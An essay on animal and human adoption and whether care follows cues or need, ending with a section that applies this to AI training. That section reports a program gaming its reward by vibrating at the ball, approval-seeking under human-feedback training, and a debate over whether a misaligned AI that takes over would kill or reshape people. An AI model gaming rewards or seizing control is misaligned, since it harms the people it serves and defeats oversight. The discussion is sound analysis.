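Hormones are not always necessary for maternal behavior. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt showed that virgin female rats, which usually avoid pups at first, begin to mother them after living with them for a while. They retrieve and lick the pups, build nests and crouch as if to nurse. In the classic experiments this took about 6 to 8 days, with a range of 2 to 11, and females without ovaries also began to mother pups. The process, called sensitization, also works in males and young rats. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* reports that it takes one day in 20-day-old female rats and seven days in adult males.

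The steady contact may work mainly by reducing a rat's fear. Coria-Avila and colleagues divide the onset of care into greater acceptance of the young, less fear or rejection of them, and more motivation to care for them. A virgin rat that avoids pups may already have some of the motivation but not act on it until a week of harmless contact has reduced its fear. This would also explain why some virgins care for pups immediately. In Herrenkohl and Lisk's *The effects of sensitization and social isolation on maternal behavior* (1973), 33 of 67 virgins retrieved strange pups straight away.

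Sensitization does not always happen. In a recent rat experiment, *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, virgins that had lived with pups since the pups' birth still did not mother them eight or nine days later. Earlier researchers had replaced the pups every day, so their virgins always had very young ones, which may explain the different results. The title of *Wired for motherhood* reports "induction of maternal care but not maternal aggression" in virgin female mice, so an animal can learn to look after young without becoming ready to fight for them.

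Pregnancy and birth make a female rat maternal within hours, whereas a virgin takes days. Coria-Avila and colleagues describe an experiment in which few pregnant rats retrieved another female's pups 24 hours before giving birth, but up to 80% did so 12 hours before. When researchers put an estrogen-blocking drug into the medial preoptic area of the brain, none of the treated females retrieved pups 12 hours before birth. Those that then gave birth normally mothered their pups as usual, but those that had a caesarean almost entirely failed to mother their own pups. Estrogen and the physical experience of birth can therefore partly substitute for each other, and kinship had no visible effect when both were missing.

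A carer's sex can also affect how it responds to young, even when it has not bred recently. Konerding, Zimmermann and colleagues (2016), in *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal*, played kitten calls to 17 adult cats while each was drinking, and timed how soon it turned to the loudspeaker. Females turned about 10% faster to calls from kittens being handled than to calls from kittens left alone. Males turned equally fast to both. None of the females was pregnant or nursing, and those that had raised kittens did not differ detectably from those that had not, though there were only four of each. Turning towards a sound within a second is a sign of attention, but caring for a kitten might still depend on experience.

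### The parenting cells in the mouse brain

These influences appear to meet in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. It receives information about smells and sends signals to the dopamine system, which drives animals to pursue things. Coria-Avila and colleagues report that damage to the medial preoptic area reduces parental behaviour in male rats, and that blocking prolactin receptors there stops mice from retrieving pups.

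In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard University identified some of the cells involved. These cells contain galanin, a small molecule that nerve cells use for signalling, and some of them become active when male or female mice look after pups. Destroying the galanin cells in this region severely impaired parenting in both sexes. The researchers also used light to switch the cells on in virgin males, which normally attack pups. The males stopped attacking and groomed the pups.

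Virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal system, which detects certain chemical signals, cared for pups instead of attacking them. A male that kills pups therefore already has the ability to care for them, and a chemical signal seems to be part of what stops it. An observer who saw only the killing could miss this ability.

In 2018 Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that galanin cells with connections to different parts of the brain handle different aspects of parenting, such as grooming pups or making the effort to reach them. In 2023 Kohl's group in London found that estrogen and progesterone act directly on these cells during pregnancy. Progesterone makes lasting changes to the cells' connections, and the cells then respond more strongly and selectively to pups. In the same year another group found cells in a neighbouring area of the female mouse brain that drive females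 to kill pups. Those cells and the parenting cells inhibit each other, and motherhood shifts the balance towards care. Oxytocin, a hormone released during birth and suckling, also has a role. *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell* found that, in mice, oxytocin receptors in part of the brain's reward system are necessary for maternal behaviour to begin.

The experiments with light are the best evidence here that the carer's internal state can decide the outcome, because the pup stayed the same and the researchers changed only the male's brain. The experiments do not show what these cells normally respond to in a pup, because the light activates them directly. A cell that becomes active when a mouse grooms a pup could be responding to a smell, or to something closer to the presence of a helpless infant.

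### Whether the carer's own young are safe

In guinea pigs, circumstances can also change the response. A mother has only two teats but often has more than two pups. For *Vocal mother-offspring communication in guinea pigs*, Kober, Trillmich and Naguib (2008) moved newborn pups between litters so that 13 mothers had two pups each and 15 had four. Most of the mothers were raising only foster pups. On the seventh day the researchers put each mother in an arena with two hungry pups, waited until both were suckling, and played the calls of a stranger's pup from the far side for 15 minutes.

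All but one of the mothers of four left the suckling pups at least once. Mothers of two left significantly less often and later, and most stayed. The error-cost rule would predict this, since a mother of two with both pups beneath her knows, in effect, that the caller can't be hers, while a mother of four is missing two pups and the caller might be one of them.

But that cannot be the whole explanation, because mothers of two still responded less in a second experiment, in which 22 of the mothers heard calls when they had no pups with them and any of their pups might have been calling. Mothers of two also called back less and spent less time near the loudspeaker on day 20 than on day 8. Mothers of four showed no such decline, and they weaned their pups at 30 days on average, compared with 25 for mothers of two. Kober and colleagues think that a larger litter stimulates its mother more and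 so keeps her responsive. If so, the pups she already has partly determine how she treats a strange one.

The deer experiments showed a similar contrast. A white-tailed mother did not answer the calls when she could see her own fawn, but a mule deer did. The University of Winnipeg's page *Susan Lingle* says that a white-tailed mother first checks whether the fawn is hers. According to Newswise's *Mule deer moms to the rescue*, white-tailed mothers that came close to the speaker tended to withdraw at once, while the mule deer stayed for as long as the calls played, twisting and turning as if to face an attacker.

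The error-cost rule easily explains how white-tailed deer respond but fits mule deer poorly, because a mule deer whose fawn is at her side does not help it by running to another fawn. Lingle thinks that a rigid, aggressive response to the sound itself helps mule deer fawns survive. Stopping to check would presumably delay a mother when her own fawn was under attack. To explain the mule deer, the rule would then have to apply to the habit of running, averaged over all the cries a mother hears. Responding so rigidly to the sound looks like cue-directed care, though a mother who believed that a coyote had hold of a fawn would also stay while it screamed.

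### How a ewe becomes attached to one lamb

Within a few hours, ewes go from being ready to accept almost any newborn lamb to accepting only one. Pregnant ewes avoid the smell of amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a lamb in the womb, but around the time of birth they become strongly attracted to it, even if it doesn't come from their own lamb. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved* notes that ewes that have just given birth are more attracted to a model lamb smeared with amniotic fluid than to a clean one. The model needs no care, so at this point the ewe is following a cue. Washing the fluid off a real newborn often disrupts mothering, especially by inexperienced ewes. Coria-Avila and colleagues describe the same effect in dogs, which reject washed puppies but accept them again after the puppies are bathed in amniotic fluid.

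The ewe learns the lamb's smell while she licks it. The learning takes two to four hours, according to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*. She can recognise the smell only within about 25 centimetres, so she checks a lamb when it comes to the udder. From around 12 hours after the birth, she can also recognise her lamb from a distance by sight and voice. Experience seems to speed up learning by sight and voice but not by smell, judging by the title of *Maternal experience influences the establishment of visual/auditory, but not olfactory recognition* (Keller, Meurisse and colleagues, 2003).

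The preference can appear early. *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation* reports a test that presented ewes with their own lamb and a strange one about two hours after the birth. The table gives average results for the nine first-time mothers. Ewes bleat at a low pitch to lambs they accept and at a high pitch when they are rejecting a lamb or upset.

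| Behaviour of first-time mothers | Own lamb | Strange lamb |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pitched bleats | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| High-pitched bleats | 2.9 | 20.8 |
| Time the lamb spent near the udder | 27.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Aggressive acts | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The 12 experienced mothers were even more aggressive towards strange lambs (3.4 acts on average), although their bleating differed less clearly between the two lambs. These ewes had been short of food during pregnancy, so the figures may not apply to well-fed ewes.

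Before a ewe bonds with her own lamb, another newborn can take its place equally well. In a study of the sheep brain, *Interactions with the young down-regulate adult olfactory neurogenesis*, the newborn lambs were too weak to feed, so the researchers gave the mothers other newborns from the flock. They could do this because earlier studies had found that adoption at birth does not harm the relationship between ewe and lamb.

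The period of acceptance can also reopen. A lamb's passage through the birth canal stretches the cervix, which causes the ewe's brain to release oxytocin. Pressing on and stretching the cervix by hand has a similar effect, and it can make a ewe accept a strange lamb up to 27.5 hours after she has given birth. Kendrick and Keverne (1991), in *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, tried this on ewes whose ovaries they had removed. Two days of estrogen alone did not make the ewes more maternal or less aggressive towards lambs. Adding five minutes of mechanical stimulation made the ewes that had been mothers before bleat softly to lambs and mother them, although the lambs had not changed.

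Shepherds have long used a different method, which changes the lamb instead of the ewe. If a ewe's lamb dies, they skin it and fit the skin like a jacket over an orphan. The ewe sniffs the orphan at her udder, smells her own lamb and lets the orphan suckle. After a few days the shepherd takes the skin off, and the ewe will usually still accept the orphan. The rump is probably the most important part to cover, because ewes identify a lamb largely by the smell around its anus.

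When a ewe accepts an orphan wearing a jacket that smells of her own lamb, she directs her care at one individual but gives it to another. She is attached to one lamb but can only pick it out by its smell, so she accepts another lamb with the same smell. Attachment to one animal therefore still depends on cues. It replaces a broad cue, which nearly every newborn lamb has, with a narrow one that normally belongs to a single lamb.

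### Readiness and attachment in long adoptions

Care therefore has at least two stages. A carer first becomes ready to respond to a broad class of young, and may then become attached to one of them. Coria-Avila and colleagues similarly distinguish acceptance, in which a carer lets any newborn come close, from recognition, in which it lets only particular ones do so. A penguin that kidnaps a chick is ready to respond but apparently never becomes attached, while a ewe six hours after giving birth is usually both ready and attached.

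Readiness helps to explain who adopts and when. The dolphin in French Polynesia and the lioness in the Gir forest were already mothering their own young when they took in another species' infant, so they were probably ready to accept one. Other adopters may have become ready through contact. The vampire bat BD began to produce milk with no sign of pregnancy, and the capuchin Dendê had lived in the same group as the marmoset for about four months before she took over its care. Both cases resemble the sensitized rats, though nobody measured either animal's hormones. Readiness alone should produce short episodes of care, because it is not tied to any one infant and can fade. Some dolphins keep another species' calf for only a few hours, which would fit this.

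An adoption that lasts for years needs something more, because the cues that started the care weaken as the infant's cries, size and smell change. Attachment would explain why a carer goes on. A dolphin that mothered a young whale for over three years may have responded to its need only once, at the start, and then continued because she was attached to it. The length of an adoption is therefore good evidence of attachment but poor evidence of what first drew the carer to the infant. Devotion to one infant also doesn't imply concern for others in the same position, since a bonded ewe will butt away a hungry orphan.

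Besides attachment, continued stimulation from young can prolong care, whichever young provide it. Rats accept strange pups readily and for a long time, and Kober and colleagues mention that a mother rat will go on producing milk far past normal weaning if researchers keep replacing her pups with younger ones. The young whale, which suckled and kept pushing into the place beneath the dolphin's belly, may have sustained her care in the same way. To tell whether attachment or stimulation sustains care, researchers would have to offer the carer a second infant, as similar to the first as possible, and see whether she accepted it in the first one's place. They do this routinely with sheep, but nobody has done it with an animal that adopted across species in the wild.

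## Testing whether care follows the young one's need

A dolphin that refused a substitute calf would show that she was attached to the one she had. Her refusal would not explain why she took that calf in. If she did so because it needed a carer, her care should pass three tests:

1. Reach: it goes to needy young that lack the usual cues.
2. Stopping: it ends when the cues are still there but the need is gone.
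3. Fit: it changes form to suit what this particular young one needs.

Mule deer barely reacted to a played-back eland cry but ran to a synthetic call. These experiments come close to testing whether care extends to young in need and whether it stops when the need ends. But both tests require a carer that could have noticed the need, or noticed that it had gone, and the deer could only hear a hidden loudspeaker. An adult kangaroo that drives off the orphan in front of her is better evidence than a deer that ignores a low-pitched cry from the bushes.

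A cue tends to produce the same response whatever caused it, so a carer who varies her response to suit the cause is better evidence that care follows the young one's need. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), the primatologist Frans de Waal uses the term "targeted helping" for help based on understanding another's specific situation. For example, an ape mother may hear her youngster whimper because it can't get across to the next tree, then come back, sway her own tree towards it and drape her body across the gap. If she were responding only to the whimper, she could have held or nursed the youngster, which would probably have quietened it without getting it across.

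De Waal also describes two chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Krom wanted a tyre with water in it, but it hung on a log behind at least six heavy tyres, and she gave up after pulling at it for more than ten minutes. Jakie, a seven-year-old she had looked after when he was younger, then took the tyres off one by one and carried the tyre with water to her upright, without spilling any. His help closely fitted her problem, but he knew her well, so the story is better evidence that chimpanzees can understand a need than that they would help any animal that had one. De Waal concedes that such anecdotes can be interpreted in several ways.

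Failing the test of fit proves less than passing it, because a carer may be concerned but not know what to do. After a poacher shot a young elephant called Tina, her family tried to lift her, and one of them fetched a trunkful of grass and tried to push it into her mouth. The grass was useless to her, but the attempt suggests concern. De Waal thinks that apches can to some extent take another's perspective and that monkeys probably can't. A monkey's failure is therefore strong evidence against concern only if she already knew how to give the care the infant needed.

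A carer may also want relief for herself. De Waal calls this personal distress and distinguishes it from concern for the other. When a punished rhesus monkey infant keeps screaming, other infants embrace it, mount it or even pile on top of it, and he thinks they are trying to calm themselves. A carer who wanted only to calm herself would settle for anything that stopped the noise. An infant that became too weak to cry would no longer trouble her, even though it needed more help.

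### The howler infants on Jicarón

According to National Geographic's *These capuchins are abducting babies from howler monkeys*, a camera on the Panamanian island of Jicarón first recorded a capuchin carrying an infant howler monkey on 26 January 2022. The capuchin was an unidentified young male. The next day a male the researchers named Joker had the same infant, and he kept it until at least 3 February. The researchers wondered at first whether the howlers had abandoned it.

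As far as anyone can tell, the howler infants had not been abandoned. IMPRS-QBEE reports that the cameras also recorded howler parents calling to their infants from nearby trees. Over 15 months, five young male capuchins carried at least 11 infants, all less than four weeks old, for up to nine days each. Lisa Corewyn, a howler specialist, confirmed that the infants were different individuals. At least four died, and the researchers suspect that none survived, because the males had no milk.

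The males' behaviour fails the test of stopping in two ways. The infants already had parents when the males took them, so they did not need new carers. Smithsonian magazine's *Monkey-Nappers! A Group of Capuchin Monkeys Caught on Camera* also reports, citing study leader Zoë Goldsborough, that the males whose infants were seen to die kept carrying them, often in one hand, once they were too weak to cling, and that some carried them for a day or so after death. Ape mothers sometimes carry their own dead infants too, so carrying after death is weak evidence by itself.

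The carrying also didn't fit what the infants needed. A male capuchin can't make milk, but he could have let the infant go while its parents were calling. Popular Science's *Capuchin monkeys kidnap baby howler monkeys, shocking scientists* reports that the males instead kept the infants from escaping. A capuchin may not understand that a howler infant is starving or that the calls come from its parents, but he doesn't need to understand either to let go of a struggling infant, so ignorance is only a partial excuse.

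The males were probably not caring for the infants at all. They did not hurt, eat or play with them, and they carried on with their normal activities, including cracking nuts with stone tools while an infant clung to them. The rest of the group gave the males no extra attention. Goldsborough and her colleagues describe the carrying as a social tradition that began with one male and spread to four others by imitation, as chimpanzees have copied one another in wearing a blade of grass in the ear. Meg Crofoot, a co-founder of the project, suspects the males were bored, since the island has no predators and few competitors for food. If she is right, an infant may have appealed to a male because other males had one.

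The case is therefore weak evidence of what female capuchins respond to when they mother an infant. It is more useful as a warning against judging care by its outcome, because an infant's survival depends on its age and on who has milk as well as on what motivated the carer. An older howler that could already feed itself might have survived the same treatment, and a researcher who saw it travelling with the group months later might well have classed it with the adopted marmoset.

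### The Samburu lioness

The lioness in Kenya's Samburu reserve, whom local people named Kamunyak, "the miracle one", took her first oryx calf around New Year 2002 and kept it for about two weeks. Lions normally eat oryx, which are large antelopes. IOL's *Lioness adopts another newborn antelope* reports that a male lion seized the calf while the lioness slept, and Dawn's *Lioness, antelope in unique company* reports that she tried to fight him off. She took a second calf on 14 February, and Reuters' *KENYA* describes a third, five days old, that wardens found with her at Easter. Ewaso Lions, a conservation group working in the area, counts six in all.

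Kamunyak gave up a good deal for the calves. She stopped hunting after she took the second one. Save the Elephants' *The amazing story of the Lioness and her baby Oryx* describes her growing thin and badly needing sleep as she followed a wandering calf during the day, when lions normally rest.

Kamunyak doesn't pass the test of reach, because it requires a young one in need and the oryx calves she took had mothers. She does show that a lioness can accept a very wide range of young, perhaps anything newborn that doesn't run from her, since a newborn oryx has hooves and long legs and presumably doesn't smell like a cub. She does badly on the test of stopping, because she kept the calves even though their mothers were near enough to feed them.

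The African Wildlife Foundation's *Kenyan Lioness Adopts Another Oryx* reports that the day after Kamunyak took the second calf, she let its mother feed it and then chased the mother away. The article treats this as evidence that she knew what the calf was, whereas animal behaviourists had said she probably mistook the first calf for a cub. Kamunyak could not feed the calf herself, so letting its mother do so gave it what it needed. Reuters reports that she also let the natural mothers of her other calves feed them.

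Kamunyak may have let the mother feed the calf for reasons other than its hunger. Lionesses nurse one another's cubs, so a lioness who took the calf for a cub might also let another female suckle it. She may also have come to tolerate oryx in general by then. The chief warden told reporters that she followed herds of them without ever killing one and hunted other animals when she was hungry. If she was responding to the calf's hunger, she did so very unevenly. She chased the mother away each time, although the calf would have been better off leaving with its mother. Two days after the feeding, wardens found the calf so frail that they tranquillised it and took it away.

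These are news reports, and nobody made systematic observations like those Izar and colleagues made of the marmoset. Dawn's *Lioness’ queer maternal match* mentions a theory that people gave the lioness the second calf to attract tourists. It also reports that some scientists thought she had lost a cub or could not have one. If they are right, she adopted because of her own state rather than the calf's, which would fit the way she took one calf after another.

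### What the capuchins changed for the marmoset

The marmoset is a fairer case for the test of fit, because its foster mothers were experienced and it differed from a capuchin infant in several ways that called for different care. Izar and colleagues recorded some adjustment. Juvenile capuchins used less force when playing with the marmoset, to suit its lower weight and strength. Dendê, its second foster mother, answered some of its calls and also fetched it when other capuchins gave alarm calls. The danger, rather than any sound from the marmoset, seems to have prompted her to fetch it.

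Dendê also seems to have stayed closer to the marmoset than a capuchin mother would to an infant of that age, though there is only one comparison to go on. Dendê accounted for 55 of the 95 records of a neighbour within two metres of the marmoset. For the young capuchin that the researchers watched alongside it, the mother accounted for 23 of 122. The marmoset could not leap as far between trees as a capuchin and sometimes fell behind, so it may have needed more supervision. But they may have stayed close mostly because the marmoset followed her.

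All of these responses are ordinary capuchin behaviour towards small infants. There is no clear evidence that the capuchins adjusted their care where the marmoset's needs differed from a capuchin infant's. Marmoset parents use calls to coordinate feeding with their young, but capuchin mothers do not. The marmoset called in 7% of the samples and the young capuchin in fewer than 1%, and the capuchins did not visibly respond on the day the marmoset was apparently left behind. They let it take food from them, as they do with their own young. Observers saw it eat gum from trees three times, a common marmoset food that capuchins don't eat, and it evidently found the gum for itself.

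Some of the adjustment came from the marmoset. Young marmosets are almost entirely independent by 9 to 12 weeks, but this one behaved like an infant for much longer, which Izar and colleagues regard as flexibility on its part. When an infant adapts to its carer, she can seem well suited to it even if she has only one way of mothering. To show that a capuchin adjusts her care to a marmoset's needs, researchers would need to see her do something for it that she would not do for a young capuchin, and nobody reported that.

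### People who adopt

Human adoptive parents know that the child is not their own, so they can't be making a mistake about kinship. Gibson (2009) explains that, on a strict reading of kin selection, adopted children should suffer abuse, neglect and murder at higher rates than stepchildren, because they share no genes with anyone in the household. Gibson tested a milder prediction, that parents with both genetic and adopted children would invest more in the genetic ones.

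The sociologists Hamilton, Cheng and Powell compared whole families in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), using a large American survey of young schoolchildren. They measured parental investment, the resources that parents devote to a child. In the basic comparison, families with two adoptive parents invested more than every other type of family, including those with two biological parents.

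Comparisons between adoptive and biological families favour the adoptive ones for reasons that have little to do with biology. People who adopt have usually gone to great trouble to become parents, agencies screen them, and they tend to be better off. *Adoption Status and Parental Investments* (2021) notes that recent studies found that adoptive parents invest as much as biological parents or more, but that most of these studies compared different families. Comparing adopted and biological siblings in the same household is better because they have the same parents, with the same income and attitudes.

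Gibson made that comparison and found, against the prediction, that parents invested more in their adopted children than in their genetic ones. The adopted children were also more likely to have been arrested, to have received public assistance and to have needed treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems, and they had completed fewer years of school. Gibson concludes that parents gave the adopted children more because those children needed more, not because the parents favoured them. In Gibson's view, stepfamilies differ because a stepparent often takes on a child for the sake of a partner, whereas adoptive parents set out to raise a child.

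If Gibson is right, human adoptive care follows the child's need, at least in amount. This is uncertain because an arrest or an addiction is hard for a parent to overlook, and a child with less visible troubles might have received less help. Parents with both adopted and biological children also rate the adopted ones higher on unfavourable traits, though no lower on favourable ones, so the extra help does not seem to come from a more favourable view of them.

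Human adopters can also pass the test of reach in a way that no animal could. Many people decide to adopt before they have seen a particular child, and some commit to a child they know only from a file. A written description has none of the smell, sound or feel that triggers care in a ewe. De Waal gives the similar example of people sending money to victims of a distant tsunami, although news footage of those victims contains many cues that can prompt care.

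But people may not adopt because of the child's need. Gibson mentions that adoption lets childless couples live more in step with social norms. Many also hope for a healthy baby while older children wait for a home, which is hard to explain by need alone. Once the child arrives, parents get attached, and most still care about a grown son or daughter who no longer needs looking after. This would count against them if we test whether care stops when the need does, so the test works only for care that comes before attachment.

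### What the care is about

Even researchers who knew everything about how the capuchins came to carry the marmoset might disagree about whether the capuchins had made a mistake, because they might disagree about what the care was for.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a response is about whatever condition explained its success in evolutionary history. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, but if it snaps at a pellet it makes an error, because snapping fed its ancestors by catching flies. By the same reasoning, a deer that runs to a seal pup's cry makes an error, because running to cries helped its ancestors only when there was a fawn to save. The capuchins' care for the marmoset was also an error, however well the marmoset did.

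Karen Neander also relied on evolutionary function but came to a different conclusion about whether the animal makes a mistake in such cases. She asked what its perceptual system evolved to detect, which in the frog is something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore detected correctly, even though it gets no food. Likewise, a deer whose hearing evolved to detect cries of a certain pitch and structure does not misperceive a seal pup whose cry has both. She would be misperceiving if she ran to birdsong.

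Jerry Fodor thought that evolution could not settle this kind of disagreement. If nearly every small dark thing over the pond was a fly, a frog that snapped at flies and one that snapped at small dark things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of descendants, so selection could not have favored either. The objection applies whenever someone infers the target of care from the function of care. Among the capuchins' ancestors, "my infant", "a capuchin infant", "a small creature that clings" and "a helpless young one" nearly always picked out the same animal.

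Millikan's account can answer part of this. Flies fed the frog because they were food, not because they were dark. Likewise, the mother's genes benefited from the rescue of a fawn, not from the pitch of its voice, so the target can't be a pitch. The account is less useful for choosing between kinship and need, because the benefit in Hamilton's rule is rB, relatedness multiplied by the recipient's gain, and helping achieves nothing if either is zero. The condition that explains past success is therefore something like "a relative in need". A marmoset is in need but isn't related to the capuchins, so on this account their care met only half of the condition.

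De Waal argues that a behaviour's evolutionary history is the wrong place to look for an animal's motive, because behaviour often acquires motivational autonomy, meaning that what moves the animal is independent of what the behaviour evolved to achieve. Sex evolved for reproduction, but as far as we know animals are unaware of the connection, so they can't be seeking offspring when they mate. Likewise, a capuchin knows nothing about genes and can't be trying to spread them. De Waal cites primates that look after unrelated orphans, and a bonobo that tried to rescue an injured bird, as cases in which empathy extends beyond the context in which it evolved. He would see the marmoset's adoption as real care for an infant, not a mistake by the carer.

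He does not reject the evolutionary account. He holds that empathy is stronger towards similar and close individuals, so on average it directs help to kin and to those who may return it. His disagreement with Millikan is partly about words, since she can agree that the capuchin felt concern and he can agree that the concern was wasted in evolutionary terms. They still disagree about which of these facts determines what the care was about.

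Motivational autonomy, however, does not settle whether an animal is responding to a cue or to the role. A deer, for example, could be sincerely and autonomously moved by a sound of about 900 Hz. De Waal's definition of the altruistic impulse covers both help given in reaction to begging or distress signals, which might be a response to a cue, and help given at the sight of another in need, which might be a response to the role.

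Fodor's objection concerns what selection could distinguish, so it does not apply to de Waal's view. Two carers with identical ancestral records may behave differently today if someone separates the cue from the need. Fodor's own theory of content also depends on the present. Roughly, a response is about fawns rather than cries if cries produce it only because fawns do, and fawns would still produce it even if cries did not.

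His condition suggests an experiment. Researchers could play a fawn's call from a speaker in plain view until a deer learned that no fawn was ever beside it, then let her hear the same call from a live fawn. If she ignored the speaker but ran to the fawn, the call mattered to her as a sign of a fawn. If she kept running to the speaker, the call probably mattered in itself. The mule deer that stayed throughout the playback point towards the second result, but they had not had the chance to learn that no fawn was there.

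If a carer accepted infants that were silent, washed, or the wrong size and colour, a sceptic could still explain this by adding to the list of cues the carer responds to. But if those cues picked out needy infants under every variation, responding to them would in practice be a way of perceiving need, and it would hardly matter which description we used.

### The odds

Cases such as these move the odds between role-directed and cue-directed care by different amounts. The rule is

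odds after = odds before × P(result if role-directed) / P(result if cue-directed)

where P is the probability of seeing the result. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The calculation starts from even odds, as if we had no idea which kind of care a species gives.

| Result | P if role-directed | P if cue-directed | Odds, role to cue | Chance that care is role-directed |
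|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a needy infant that has the usual cues | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| Refuses a needy infant that lacks them | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Accepts a needy infant that lacks them | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 to 1 | 88% |

A typical adoption, such as the marmoset's, is about equally likely under either hypothesis, so it hardly changes the odds of role-directed care. Ten such adoptions, if independent, would multiply those odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A single refusal would divide them by 3, more than cancelling all ten. Refusals missing from the published record are therefore a serious problem. Starting from even odds, someone who read only about the ten adoptions would put the chance of role-directed care at 72%, but learning of one unreported refusal would lower it to 46%.

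The table gives a role-directed carer a 0.30 chance of refusing because she may have young of her own to feed, or be short of food. That figure applies only if she noticed the need. If there is only an even chance that she did, and a carer who hasn't noticed refuses nine times in ten, her chance of refusing is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60. A refusal then lowers the odds of role-directed care only to 1 to 1.5, a probability of 40%. This problem affects the test with eland calls, since a deer far from a speaker could easily fail to realise that a calf was in trouble.

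The twelve orphaned kangaroos that found no foster mother were probably refused for shared reasons, such as their age, so the refusals are worth little more than one or two independent observations. Multiplying the odds by one third for each orphan would therefore be wrong. It would turn even odds into about 1 to 530,000, which evidence from one park in Victoria cannot justify. The starting odds also matter. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of role-directed care would be at 4 to 3 after one clear refusal and still lean that way.

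The Jicarón males don't fit into the table, because it compares two kinds of care and copying a companion may be neither. The Samburu lioness fits badly, because the calves she took had mothers. The closest match to the second row is a newborn lamb with the amniotic fluid washed off. It needs its mother as much as any other lamb does, and she is close enough to notice, but inexperienced ewes in particular often fail to mother it. Experienced ewes fail less often, which could mean that they respond to the lamb's need or that they have learned other cues besides the smell of the fluid. Researchers could test this by also removing those cues, one at a time, from a lamb that still needed feeding.

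## Applying the findings to AI systems' care for people

Someone who takes heart from the marmoset's adoption might reason from it to AI systems like this:

1. Animals sometimes care for young that are unrelated to them, even young of another species.
2. This shows that their care follows the functional role of a dependent young one that needs a carer.
3. Care that an AI system learned from human data would follow the role too.
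4. The system's care would therefore reach real people, even in situations unlike any in its training.

The capuchins, the dolphin and the Gir lioness are enough to establish premise 1, but that premise is only about what sometimes happens, and the conclusion is about what an AI system would reliably do. None of the twelve orphaned kangaroos in Victoria found a foster mother, and an AI system that cared for people that unreliably would be of little use.

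Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because nearly all the young that animals adopt show the usual cues for care as well as needing it. Where researchers have separated the two, animals have mostly followed the cue, as the mule deer did with the eland's cry. Human adopters are the best evidence for role-directed care, since some commit to a child they know only from a file. A defender of the argument could therefore start from people instead of other animals. This would also improve the argument, because AI systems learn from human writing and judgements.

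### What training rewards

Even if some human care follows the role, a system that learns to write like caring people has not necessarily learned to care. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) describes several training methods and the relationship between person and machine that each implies.

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that awards points, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as many as it can. In the 1990s two graduate students gave a football-playing program a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball, a cue for good play. The program learned to follow this cue by going up to the ball and vibrating its paddle, which counted as taking possession many times a second.

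In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a person's goal from their behavior and adopts it as its own. Researchers at Stanford used the method to teach a radio-controlled helicopter to perform stunts. It comes closer to role-directed care because its target is whatever the person is trying to achieve. But Christian points out that it works only for things people can demonstrate, which is a problem for someone who can hardly move, and that looking after someone often means refusing what they ask for.

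Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer, and the system is rewarded for producing the kind they pick. People usually approve of a system that is helping them, just as a fawn's cry usually comes from a fawn in trouble. If approval and benefit always went together in training, a system that pursued approval and one that pursued people's benefit would earn the same rewards. Fodor's objection about the frog therefore applies to training as well as to natural selection, and premise 3 remains open.

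### A little kindness

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended a modest form of premise 3 in an online exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean, roughly, the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He disputes that AI systems would care so little about people that they would kill everyone just to use their atoms, though he thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

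Christiano's evidence comes from humans, who care a little about actual cows getting what they want. They don't merely like the look of cows, which well-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy better. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting whatever weak agents exist. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seem to him about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds their confidence strange because the only intelligent species we have seen is far above that level.

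One objection is that human kindness is only misdirected care for kin or babies. Christiano replies that AI systems undergo their own selection, which could also lead to kindness, since developers train them to do what people like and to imitate people known to be kind. Humans evolved some kindness without anyone deliberately selecting for it.

Christiano's claim is about what human care is aimed at, not how strong it is. People kill cows in enormous numbers, and he accepts that they do so when it meaningfully serves another goal, but he argues that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

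Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense. He might pay five dollars for all fish to get what they want, but he would rather spend the money on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would try to improve it rather than grant its wishes. He also thinks that "satisfying preferences" leaves too much open. For example, it is unclear whether a kind AI that tried to give a baby what it wanted would let the baby grow up.

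Christiano answered that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else. He said they would ask the creatures what they wanted and leave them some control over their own lives, which doesn't require a perfect theory of another being's interests. The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

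In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion to their book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue at more length that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target". They suggest that even people who want to conserve nature would probably edit out child-killing mosquitoes and the cruellest parasites if they could, and that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit humans too. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, because they don't expect an AI to acquire such preferences in the first place. They allow that people might one day hit the target, perhaps by building an AI that aims at whatever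 people are trying to do, but they don't expect this from current methods in a race between developers.

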